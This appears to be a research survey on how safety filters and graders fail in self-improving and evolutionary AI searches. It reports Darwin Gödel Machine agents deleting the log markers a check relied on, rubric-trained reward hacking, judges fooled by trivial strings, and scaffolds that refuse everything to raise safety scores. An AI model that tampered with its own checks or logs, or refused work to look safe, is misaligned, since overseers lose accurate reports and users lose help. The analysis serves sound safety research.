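Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five votes had mixed results. The average fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72B model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7B model. Fine-tuning worked much better. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The new 7B judge accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time on average, and its agreement with people was as good as GPT-4o's. The strings weren't in the added data, so the judge had learned something more general. However, testing on a fixed list can't show what a policy would find by training against the judge.

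Newer judges do better on these patterns, though not uniformly. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected almost every pattern but accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted only "Thought process:", on 1.5% of problems, and "True", on 0.4%, so the researchers decided it was too hard to fool to be worth a training run. These results are evidence of progress, but the patterns had been published by then, and a judge that rejects them may still have flaws that nobody has listed.

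A judge can also apply its instructions correctly and still miss flaws because the instructions are incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a strong judge that checked answers against a list of criteria (a rubric). Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. Training had made the answers better on the criteria in the rubric but worse on those it left out, and a judge that applied the same rubric more accurately wouldn't have prevented that.

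## Evolved agents that face a safety check

The earlier experiments searched over images, prompts, puzzles and answers, none of which could change the system that graded them. An agent that rewrites its own code sometimes can, because that code may include part of the grading system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-ended search over such agents. In one experiment, an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that a check relied on.

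### An archive of agents that edit themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks instead. It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code. The code gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The search changes the code but not the model's weights.

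On SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from Python projects, each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model (OpenAI's o1) reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement in a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to another 140.
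5. The archive stores the child if it runs and can still edit code, however few tasks it solved.

The last step is a gate, but a loose one, and 51.3% of the children passed it. The score matters more when the search chooses parents. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents. The first solves 50% of its tasks and has four children, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The second solves 40%, the third solves 20%, and neither has children, so their weights are 0.269 and 0.047. The second agent then has a 65% chance of becoming the next parent, compared with 24% for the first and 11% for the third.

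Zhang and colleagues call the factor 1 / (1 + n) a novelty bonus, but it depends only on n, the number of children an agent has. A near copy of an existing agent gets the same bonus as a very different agent with the same number of children, so the pressure towards novelty is weaker than in novelty search, which measures differences in behaviour.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share solved rose from 14% to 38%. The table compares the full system with three simpler versions.

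| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive clearly helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent did worse than their own parents, and a search that kept only agents that improved on their parents would have discarded both. But the Polyglot gain is smaller on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks used to select the best agent. That agent solved 38% of those 50 tasks and 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both.

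These runs had no safety filter. The agents worked in isolated sandboxes with time limits, and people monitored the changes to their code. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour. The model that proposed improvements had access to the benchmark's private tests, so an agent could have gained points by storing the answers in its code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

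### The removed markers

Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with a different goal, to see whether the search could produce agents that didn't make up tool use. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes did this when its input grew very long. In one case, it wrote out a command that runs a project's tests, followed by a detailed report that all six had passed in 0.001 seconds, though it hadn't run anything.

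An automatic check looked for invented tool use. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code added special markers to the log. The check searched Claude's plain text for the same markers, which shouldn't appear there. If it found one, Claude had imitated the record of a tool call without making one.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for having no invented tool use in the log. It could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to Claude, but only if the log had no invented tool use. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2. The researchers hid the functions that performed the check from the agents during self-modification and told the agents not to change the markers.

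The search ran for 150 iterations. Agent 96 (Zhang and colleagues' "node 96") had the second-highest score, an average of 1.67, which corresponds to five of the six available points. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls, which made invented calls easier to detect. Later versions tried various remedies, such as deleting a reported tool call from Claude's text if the agent's code found that no tool had run.

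Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications to the starting agent. The second removed the code that added the markers, so the check could not detect that Claude was still making up tool use. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking and compare it to reward hacking.

The agent may not have been trying to evade the check. A comment in the edited code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", and tidying a log format is ordinary programming work. But the agent still broke an explicit instruction, and the search rewarded the edit just as it would have rewarded a deliberate evasion.

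Zhang and colleagues report that objective hacking happened more often when the agents could see the checking functions. They give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. Hiding the functions evidently didn't prevent the problem. It concealed the code that searched for markers, but the code that wrote them remained in a file that every agent could edit.

Node 96 shows that a repair can closely resemble an evasion. Deleting an invented test report is useful because nobody will then rely on it. But the deletion also removes the text that the check searches, so a careless version of the same fix could raise the score without making the agent more reliable. Zhang and colleagues judged that node 96 had made real progress. They couldn't have concluded this from the score alone, since node 114 scored higher.

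Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on the judgement of its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

### Misjudged input and evidence the candidate controls

A filter can pass an unsafe candidate because it judges the evidence badly or because the evidence is false. The image classifiers judged badly, labelling static as a starfish even though they received every pixel of the picture. The marker check searched for exact matches to particular strings and correctly found none in Claude's text. It failed because the agent had changed what the absence of those strings meant.

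Suppose a filter checks the logs of programs that free up disk space and blocks any program that has deleted a user's file. If the filter is a learned classifier, it may misclassify a log in an unusual format. But if the program writes its own log, it can delete a file without recording it, and its log may then be identical to a safe program's. Any filter that uses only the log must either allow both programs or block both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

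Retraining can help when a filter misclassifies its input, as it did for some of the image classifiers, but it can't separate two programs whose logs are the same. For that, the filter needs different evidence, such as a record kept by the operating system, which the program can't edit.

Unfamiliarity also matters less when the candidate controls the evidence used in the safety check. A log with no deletions in it is completely familiar, and node 114 was only two edits away from the starting agent. Novelty pressure might make such an edit more likely by encouraging varied code changes, but the experiment didn't compare searches with and without that pressure.

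Inheritance could matter more here than in the constructed example, where each missed candidate had on average eight unsafe children and the filter missed 4.8 of them. If the children inherit code that no longer writes markers, a marker check misses all eight. Node 114 may have had no children, because the main experiments didn't let agents with perfect scores become parents, and this experiment kept most of their settings. An agent that evaded the check but scored slightly lower would still have been eligible.

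Some cases combine both failures. In the search for programming puzzles, the generator wrote comments that claimed advanced skills, and the labeller accepted them. The candidate controlled part of the evidence, and the labeller gave that part too much weight, even though the code showed the claims were false.

Dharna and colleagues make a related distinction in their anecdotes between AI systems that game a training signal and those that break the intended constraints of their environment. Node 114 did both, because it gained points without solving the problem and changed a part of the system its designers had told it to leave alone.

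*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests adding safety tests to the benchmarks, so that each agent has to pass them before it edits the next version. These tests could catch bad behavior that an independent observer sees, but they would be much weaker if they relied on logs written by the agent's own code.

Designers of newer systems take tampering into account. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that modifies its harness, the code that runs it, and warns that the agent may remove safety restrictions from the harness or get the answers directly during an evaluation instead of doing the task. The safeguards are therefore all in parts of the system that the agent can't modify, so it can't switch them off. One rejects any edit outside the harness, and another scans evaluation records for reward hacking, though such a scan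 can still make mistakes.

Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, gives agents control over more of the process. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes it as having a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the instructions for the task agent, itself, or both. The paper also describes a flaw in how programming tasks hid their tests. The agent's working copy of a project contained neither the tests nor the reference solution, but ordinary commands could retrieve both from the project's version history.

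### A search with safety as an objective

A search can also try to maximize safety instead of only checking for it. Rosser and Foerster did this with AgentBreeder, their evolutionary search over scaffolds. The search starts with seven scaffolds written by people. In each generation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes new scaffolds by changing one parent or combining two. The system then groups all the scaffolds by how similar their names and code are, which keeps several different types in the population.

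In the modes with two objectives, parents come from the Pareto front of each group. A scaffold is on the front if no other scaffold in the group does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. Suppose three scaffolds score 80, 70 and 65 for capability and 40, 60 and 55 for safety. The first two are on the front, but the third isn't, because the second scores higher on both objectives.

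AgentBreeder has three modes. Blue mode maximizes capability and safety. Red mode maximizes capability and harm, to model a designer who has unknowingly chosen a bad objective. Capable mode maximizes only capability.

The safety score came from SaladData, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A language-model judge graded the answers with yes/no questions based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a list of principles for the model's behaviour. Blue mode ran three times, each with a different capability test: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (general knowledge) or GPQA (difficult science questions). The researchers then measured helpfulness with TruthfulQA, a question set the search hadn't used. All scores in the table are out of 100.

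| Scaffold from blue mode | Safety | Capability | Best starting design's capability | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP run, best overall | 86.0 | 62.0 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU run, best overall | 84.4 | 84.0 | 81.6 | 76.0 |
| GPQA run, best overall | 49.2 | 36.8 | 32.4 | 86.8 |
| GPQA run, safest | 95.2 | 31.2 | 32.4 | 49.6 |

The safest starting design scored 40.8 for safety. The three best overall scaffolds averaged 73.2, which is 79.4% higher, the headline figure. The gains varied widely between runs, at about 111%, 107% and 21%. The gain in the GPQA run could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap.

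The scaffold from the DROP run scored 16 points below the most capable of the seven starting designs and beat only one of them, which doesn't fit Rosser and Foerster's statement that capability was maintained or improved. The often-repeated capability gain of up to 21% comes from a different GPQA scaffold than the one in the table.

Their results for the starting designs also cast doubt on the size of the safety gain. Red mode uses the same safety questions with the scoring inverted, so a design's safety and harm scores should add up to about 100. For six of the seven designs, the total is within 8 points of that. The seventh, which assigns roles to several agents, scored 18.0 for safety in the blue experiment and 46.4 for harm in the red one, a total of 64.4. If its true safety score was 53.6, as its harm score implies, the average gain over the safest starting design would be 37% instead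 of 79.4%.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites the 79.4% figure as evidence that scaffold design is an important safety variable in its own right. The DROP and MMLU runs support that claim, since their gains of more than 40 points are too large to be noise, but the exact percentage is less trustworthy.

The safest scaffold in the GPQA run had learned to refuse questions outside its domain. Rosser and Foerster found that scaffolds could raise their safety scores by answering "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to all such questions, and they excluded these scaffolds when choosing the best ones. The judge scored the refusals correctly, because a refusal is harmless, and no scaffold had tampered with the evidence. The objective gave no credit for helpfulness. Adding helpfulness as an objective would remove the reward for blanket refusals, but the search could then exploit any flaws in the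 helpfulness test.

Red mode produced a scaffold that scored 81.6 for harm, compared with 76.8 for the most harmful starting design. Because this took half as many generations as blue mode, Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find. The evidence for this is weak because the gain is less than 5 points, with overlapping confidence intervals, while two of the blue runs gained more than 40. The unsafe scaffold scored 67.7 on DROP, a capability test, which is within the range of the starting designs, so this score did not indicate that it was unsafe.

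Capable mode comes closest to a search that ignores safety. It ran for 20 generations, and its scaffolds scored only modestly higher on SaladData than the starting designs. Rosser and Foerster conclude that ignoring safety does not strongly push scaffolds to become either safer or less safe. This is some evidence against the worry about open-ended search, since the search sought capable and varied agents without making them less safe on this test. But the population was small, and the test measured only answers to harmful prompts, so it wouldn't detect a scaffold that tampers with its logs.

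### Safeguards that wear away without an attacker

Other experiments showed that self-improvement can damage an agent's safety even when nobody is trying to cause harm. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution, which they define as self-improvement that goes off course in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful results. They study four routes to it, including the tools that agents create or adopt and the workflow that coordinates several agents.

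According to the cybersecurity site Red Hot Cyber, agents that wrote their own software or used outside resources had an insecurity rate of 65.5% and identified malicious code only 20% of the time. The site also reports that in systems with several agents, adding a collective vote to the workflow cut their rejection rate for malicious code from 46.3% to 6.3%.

The 65.5% figure describes a serious problem, but without a matching figure from before the agents evolved, it doesn't show that evolving made the tools worse. The voting result does include a before-and-after comparison, in which the miss rate rose from 53.7% to 93.7% if everything the agents didn't reject counts as a miss.

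A language model's trained tendency to refuse acts as a learned filter inside the agent. One possible explanation for the drop is that the agent now votes among several attempts at a task, and an attempt that completes the task beats a refusal. The model could then be just as likely to refuse as before, but a single refusal would no longer stop the system. The filter would still work, but the workflow would overrule it, so the drop would not require unfamiliar input or false evidence.

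In AgentBreeder's capable mode, by contrast, a search for performance left safety roughly unchanged. Both results can be right, because the two experiments changed different parts of the agents and measured different harms. Still, a designer can't assume a search is harmless just because its objective doesn't reward harm. *Masked Erosion*, the study of agents that rewrite their own prompts and rules, compares parent and child agents on tasks that contain a trap, which could reveal a safeguard that the child has lost.

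Shao and colleagues propose several remedies, such as retraining for safety after each round of self-improvement, scanning outside tools, and placing "sentry" agents at critical points in the workflow. According to Red Hot Cyber's summary, none guarantees complete protection. If a sentry sits inside the workflow that the search can change, a later version could outvote it or leave it out.

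## Archived agents that keep an outdated pass

A safety check can judge a program correctly, but its verdict can become wrong later if the conditions the program runs under change. An archive makes the search more likely to rely on an outdated verdict, because it stores the verdict with the program and keeps using both. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in programs that a language model repeatedly rewrites to make them cheaper to run. This is a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.

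### A stored permission

The programs handle requests such as reading a record or writing a file, and need permission for each action. The tasks cover access to user sessions, file writes confined to one folder, approval to use a tool, and the consent of a simulated user. Each test is a stream of events that mixes requests with changes to permissions.

The environment keeps its own record of every action, so a program can't pass by leaving something out of a log. A program is unsafe if it takes any unauthorized action. To be fully correct, it must be safe and complete the permitted work, so a program that refuses everything doesn't qualify.

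Each search starts from a correct program called the founder. In the basic setup, a language model (the editor) writes two new versions per generation, and the search chooses what to run next from those two and the current program. The editor is instructed to lower cost and told that all permission rules still apply.

In the main experiment, a full permission check took 12 units, looking up a version number took 1, and carrying out the action took 1. An obvious way to use fewer units is to store the result of a check and reuse it until the permission token's version number changes. For ten identical requests, a program that checks every time uses 10 × (12 + 1) = 130 units. One that checks once and then relies on the version number uses 12 for the check, 10 for the lookups and 10 for the actions, or 32 in total.

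The shortcut is safe as long as every loss of permission changes the token's version number. After four generations, Zhang and colleagues introduced delegated permission, where a token is valid only while another grant further up the chain is valid. Revoking that grant cancels the permission but leaves the token's version number unchanged, so the program using the shortcut keeps acting on its stored decision. In a second variant, permission also depended on how sensitive a resource was, which could change without changing the token.

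### Before and after the change

Zhang and colleagues ran 72 searches, 24 with each of three editors. No test before the change involved either new rule. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor, 22 of the 24 current programs were unsafe under the new rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to miss permitted work instead. Qwen3 Coder's programs stayed correct, as did all 72 unmodified founders.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in a separate experiment where the rules never changed. Its searches selected a correct program in all 792 generations, while 45 of Qwen3 Coder's 66 searches ran an unsafe program at some point. The two experiments used different tasks, but together they show that an editor's record under one set of rules can be a poor predictor of how its programs will do under another.

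The argument about novelty concerns candidates that drift away from the filter's training data. Here the programs stayed the same and the environment changed. The tests were also explicit rules that Zhang and colleagues assume to be correct, not a learned classifier, and nobody varied the novelty pressure. The experiment therefore can't show whether novelty-seeking search produces more outdated passes. As in the earlier cases, though, a pass holds only for the conditions under which the filter gave it. *AgentEval* (2026), a framework for assessing agents, also maintains that relabelling an old pass can't make it current.

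Searches that edited the current program and tested the results under the new rules ran no unsafe program from the next generation on. The editors worked from the new rules and explicit test results, and repair may be slower without that help. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that store lessons from simulated trading, then reversed a relation the agents had learned. None of the methods adapted reliably after two examples of the new relation.

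The failures lasted in searches that chose from an archive. Such a search chooses which program to edit next and which to deploy to handle real requests. Zhang and colleagues varied whether each choice relied on stored test results or on the current tests.

| Parent chosen by | Deployed program chosen by | Unsafe at the end, of 72 | Fully correct, of 72 | Unsafe on independent tests, of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
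| Stored results | Stored results | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Current tests | Stored results | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Stored results | Current tests | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| Current tests | Current tests | 0 | 72 | 0 |

Checking only the parents removed every unsafe parent but didn't stop unsafe programs from running. The searches that used stored results to choose which programs to deploy made 132 unsafe selections after the change. In 123 of those cases, a new version that passed the current tests was already available.

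Checking only the deployed program worked much better, even though the search still chose unsafe parents 46 times. The current tests in this experiment could detect the inherited flaw, so an unsafe parent mostly wasted an edit. Unsafe parents mattered in the constructed example because their children also got past the filter. The extra checking increased average test runs per search by 23%, from 439.0 to 540.5.

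### Old scores in working archives

Zhang and colleagues ran another 48 searches to see whether the same thing happens with existing search software. Half used OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs, and half used the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring. The new permission rules took effect after eight edits.

Ranking the archive by old scores selected an unsafe program in 22 of the 48 searches, all with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor. (The match with the earlier 22 is a coincidence.) Every affected archive also held a correct program, but the ranking was still selecting the same unsafe programs after 100 edits.

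In one search, the third edit produced a program that reused stored permissions and scored 0.108. It scored zero under the new tests. The archive also held correct programs from edits 9 and 13, but the third edit's program ranked first under the old score through edit 100. The correct programs probably scored lower because proper checks use more resources.

Zhang and colleagues then made two copies of each archive as it stood after 20 edits and continued the search in both to 60 edits. One copy kept the old scores. In the other, they first retested every stored program and updated its score and the feedback given to the editor.

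| After 60 edits | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

In the search with the outdated score of 0.108, the refresh switched to the program from edit 13 before the editor had written anything new. That program already contained the repair, and only the ranking had kept it from being used.

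The independent tests combined events in ways the original tests didn't, with longer chains of permission and several tokens at once. One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission change, checking request A updated the shared number, which made the old decision for request B look current. Refreshing scores can't correct a flaw like this, because the tests that produce the new scores don't detect it.

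The pattern also appeared with Casbin, a real policy engine that decides who may do what. Selecting by old scores picked an unsafe program in 12 of 24 searches, and selecting by current tests never did. The editor this time was Sonnet, so the problem isn't limited to one editor.

These results come from permission tasks that the researchers built, with a rule change designed to break a tempting shortcut. They also tried existing customer-service tasks for airlines and shops, where the editor changed how an agent selected its conversation history. After a simulated customer withdrew permission, agents from the cost-cutting searches proposed an unauthorized change in 16 of 168 cases before evolution and 14 of 168 after it, so evolution had no clear effect on these tasks.

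Zhang and colleagues also read the code of other systems and found that neither the Darwin Gödel Machine functions they used nor the selection code of the agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* refreshes scores when the evaluation changes. This does no harm in either system, because both use a fixed benchmark. It becomes a problem if someone changes the tests partway through, or deploys an archived agent where the rules have changed.

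### Keeping stored scores current

Outdated entries affect performance as well as safety. In *Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search*, Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis (2024) ran MAP-Elites on controllers for a simulated lunar lander while the wind kept changing. They measured what share of the stored controllers would keep a place in the archive if the search re-scored all of them. The share averaged 59% without re-scoring and was 99% with a full re-scoring after each detected change.

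A method that did less retesting reached 74%. It retested a sample of entries, favouring the oldest, and took any difference from their stored values as a sign that the environment had changed. It then retested only the entries that new candidates were about to replace. That may be enough for finding better landers, but a safety filter that worked this way would leave many outdated passes in the archive. The search would still need to check each program under current conditions before deploying it.

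Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, where the search replaces its learned graders with better ones as it runs. At each replacement, the search erases only the scores that depended on the old grader, and it re-scores an old agent only when it returns to that agent. When the researchers left the old scores in place, the new ranking stayed close to the old one, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 (1 means no change in order), so the new grader had little influence on the search.

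They also limit re-scoring by spacing replacements increasingly far apart. If the search allows a replacement only when its number of evaluations has doubled since the last one, a run of 1,000 evaluations needs at most about 2,000 re-scorings. Re-scoring everything after every evaluation would take about 500,000. *Janus* (2026), a program search that uses predictions in place of more resource-intensive tests, similarly re-scores outdated entries after it refits its predictors.

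When only the grader has changed, the Red Queen Gödel Machine can avoid rerunning an agent by giving its stored outputs to the new grader. If permissions have changed, the stored outputs show what the agent did under the old rules, so the search has to run the agent again.

Another way to save work is to recheck only when something relevant changes. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that links each approval to the facts behind it. In scripted cases, it detected all 15 outdated approvals with 19 fresh reviews, while a version that responded to any change needed 23. The researchers wrote both the rules and the cases, so they knew which facts were relevant. The permission shortcut used the same approach but tracked only the token's version number, so it failed when the new rule made another fact relevant.

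A pass can also become outdated because the rest of the agent has changed. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) reports on an agent that tests each new rule before adding it to its own instructions. Its performance still declined as individually approved rules accumulated. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* therefore calls for safety checks both when an agent adopts an update and when it reuses the result.

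### When every candidate fails

Up-to-date tests don't protect anyone if the search ignores the results for the program already running. Many searches replace the current program only when a better one passes. If the current program and two new versions all fail, this "keep" rule leaves a program running that has just been found unsafe, even if no rule has changed.

In one search for a more efficient way to handle user consent, an edit cut routine overhead from 1,584 to 396 units by reusing consent without checking that it was still current. The search adopted the edited program in generation 3, when it was running only part of the test suite. The program failed the full tests from generation 4 onwards, but so did every proposed replacement, so it stayed in use until the run ended at generation 12. In 24 further test streams, it took 15 unauthorized actions.

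The remedy is a fallback rule for what to run when nothing passes. Zhang and colleagues compared the keep rule with a fallback to the founder, starting from 42 programs that had already failed. In each case, they applied both rules to the same failed program, two proposals and test results. The original program and both proposals all failed in 6 of the 42 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and in 8 with Sonnet. In all 14 of these cases, the keep rule left an unsafe program running, while the fallback ended the failure.

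That outcome is almost true by definition, since one rule runs a program known to fail and the other runs a program known to be correct. The more informative result is that even capable editors sometimes failed to produce a repair at the first attempt. After full testing began, an unsafe program ran in 346 generations across the 198 searches where the rules never changed. In each of those generations, the search had rejected all the candidates and kept the same code. Qwen3 Coder accounted for 345 of them, so better editors make the problem much rarer.

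Restoring the founder works only if the founder is still correct. Validated rollback is more general because it searches the stored programs for one that passes the current tests, and pauses if none does. Choosing the last program that passed the old tests isn't enough. In the 72 searches with changed permissions, that program was unsafe in 20 and wrong in some other way in 15.

Zhang and colleagues tested the pause by adding a requirement that every stored program failed, including the founder. Of 24 searches, 23 had a working repair after one generation, and the other took two. An operator might not accept even this short a pause in a service that people depend on.

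Rollback restores a program but doesn't undo what the program has done. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the recovery procedure in advance, including any changes to the agent's memory. It also recommends identifying irreversible actions before enabling a new version and controlling them more strictly.

While a fallback is running, the search can repair any program. In searches that started from the same 42 failures and used the keep rule and three editors that had produced them, editing the failed program left 14 searches unsafe after six generations, while editing the founder left one. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet, at most one search ended unsafe whichever program was edited.

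### What full checking costs

Strict checks would be less attractive if they removed the savings the search was meant to find. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in 288 sets of matched searches over 12 generations, with Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder as editors.

| Rule | Unsafe at the end, of 288 | Fully correct, of 288 | Running cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial tests for three generations, then full tests with the keep rule | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
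| A guard that blocks unauthorized actions as they happen | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

Some of the 60.9% came from skipping checks or work that the task required. The guard stopped every unauthorized action, but 35 of its programs still failed to do everything they should. With validated rollback and full testing, every final program was correct and average savings stayed above 43%.

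These savings exclude the cost of the tests. If each selected program handles only one batch of routine work, testing costs more than it saves. At 100 batches per program, the total cost over the run, including tests, was 35% lower than the founder's with validated rollback and 37% lower with full testing.

Half of the founders contained redundant checks, which also made saving easy. In the 48 searches with refreshed scores, the median saving was 47.9% compared with a redundant founder, but only 16.6% compared with a program that makes one full check per request. Part of the 43% therefore probably comes from removing checks that a sensible program wouldn't have made.

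## Exact tests and filters that reject the unfamiliar

The permission tests followed explicit rules, so a program couldn't pass them just by being unlike earlier programs. A learned filter can get similar protection by blocking everything that doesn't resemble known safe examples. The argument that novelty pressure makes filters miss harmful programs applies least to these two approaches. But designers can write exact tests for only some kinds of harm, and a filter that blocks the unfamiliar also blocks much of what an open-ended search is supposed to find.

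### Keeping or discarding the failures

Lehman and Stanley (2010), in *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, introduced minimal criteria novelty search, which adds a pass/fail condition to novelty search. A candidate that fails the condition gets a novelty score of zero, and the others compete on novelty as usual. They took the idea from nature, where organisms vary enormously but all have to survive and reproduce.

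Such a condition can help a search as well as restrict it. In mazes without outer walls, minimal criteria search did better than ordinary novelty search, which explored outside the maze, away from the exit.

Like other gates, this one works badly when almost every candidate fails. If the whole population scores zero, the search becomes random. Lehman and Stanley suggest putting a known acceptable candidate in the first generation. This is often easy for self-modifying agents, because the search usually starts from a working agent.

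Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, keep the failed candidates instead of discarding them. They call a candidate feasible if it meets every constraint and infeasible if it doesn't. Their search repeats four steps:

1. Test each candidate and put it in the feasible or the infeasible population.
2. Choose feasible parents by performance alone.
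3. Choose infeasible parents by how little they violate the constraints, ignoring performance.
4. Breed within each population, test the children, and put each child in the population where it belongs.

The best solutions often lie close to the boundary between feasible and infeasible, and the infeasible population explores that boundary. In one run that Kimbrough and colleagues call typical, with populations of 50, infeasible parents produced about three feasible children per generation. The infeasible parents' average constraint violation fell from 0.28 in the first hundred generations to 0.01 in the last hundred. On another problem, the search found no feasible candidate for more than 2,500 generations but still succeeded.

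This design is safer with an exact test than with a learned filter. An exact test still blocks a candidate that only just fails. But if a learned filter measured how far each candidate was from passing, selecting the infeasible candidates that came closest would make the filter's output a score to optimize. The search could then move towards unsafe candidates that the filter wrongly passes. The infeasible population also keeps unsafe candidates in use, which is harmless for equations but may not be for programs that have to run.

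### Playable maps for strategy games

Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2015), in *Constrained Novelty Search*, combined the two-population method with novelty search. They evolved strategy game maps, each a grid of tiles with obstacles, resources and a base for each player. A map is playable if units can travel from every base to every other base and every resource. A program can check this exactly by tracing paths through the open tiles.

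Random maps are rarely playable, especially large ones. About 30,000 in a million random maps were playable at 8 by 8 tiles, but only 10 in a million at 16 by 16.

Liapis and colleagues tested two versions of their method. Both choose playable parents for novelty. Feasible-infeasible novelty search (FINS) chooses unplayable parents for being close to playable, while feasible-infeasible dual novelty search (FI2NS) chooses them for novelty too. FINS measures how far a map is from being playable with the formula

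f = u_b / (B(B − 1)) + u_r / (R · B)

where B is the number of bases, R the number of resources, u_b the number of broken connections between bases, and u_r the number of broken connections between bases and resources. Suppose a map has two connected bases and four resources, and obstacles completely surround two of the resources. Four of the eight connections between bases and resources are broken, so f is 0.5. Freeing one resource lowers f to 0.25, which counts as progress even though the map is still unplayable.

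Each method had 50 runs, and each run evolved 100 maps for 100 generations. The table shows results for searches that made new maps by combining two parents. Diversity is the average share of tiles that differ between two playable maps. The averages for large maps appear to leave out runs that never found a playable map.

| Method | Small maps: playable at the end | Small maps: diversity | Large maps: runs that found a playable map | Large maps: playable at the end | Large maps: diversity |
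|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search, no constraint | 14.7 | 0.523 | 34 of 50 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Minimal criterion | 96.7 | 0.402 | 7 of 50 | 85.9 | 0.176 |
| FINS | 51.6 | 0.467 | 50 of 50 | 48.9 | 0.361 |
| FI2NS | 48.9 | 0.523 | 30 of 50 | 44.1 | 0.293 |

The minimal criterion produced the most playable maps, but they were less varied than those from the two-population methods. Novelty search without a constraint often found a single playable large map and lost it in the next generation, because the novelty score didn't favour playable maps. On small maps, FI2NS produced results as diverse as those of unconstrained search and ended with more than three times as many playable maps, so an exact constraint doesn't have to reduce diversity.

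The two-population methods also guaranteed that playable parents produced at least half of all children. Without this rule, FI2NS ended with about one playable large map instead of 44.

The simple gate did much better when the search changed one parent at a time instead of combining two. It then found a playable large map in all 50 runs, with a diversity of 0.540, compared with 0.544 for FINS and 0.523 for FI2NS. When the first generation included one playable map, the simple gate ended with 26.6 playable large maps, about twice as many as either two-population method, and its maps were at least as varied.

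Systems that evolve agents often make each new agent by editing a single parent, so a simple gate might reduce their diversity only a little. But a language model's edits differ from random changes to tiles, and Liapis and colleagues warn that their diversity measure favours mutation because it counts changed tiles directly.

Sentient Sketchbook, a tool that suggests maps while a designer is drawing one, uses their method. The suggestions are always playable, even if the designer's sketch isn't.

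### Which properties can an exact test cover?

Liapis and colleagues tested only whether maps were playable. They mention entertainment and fairness as other possible requirements, but left them out because elaborate constraints might rule out too many maps. A map can therefore pass even if all the resources are next to one player's base. The test checks only the paths, so passing such a map is not an error. Novelty pressure could favour these maps if the archive doesn't contain any yet.

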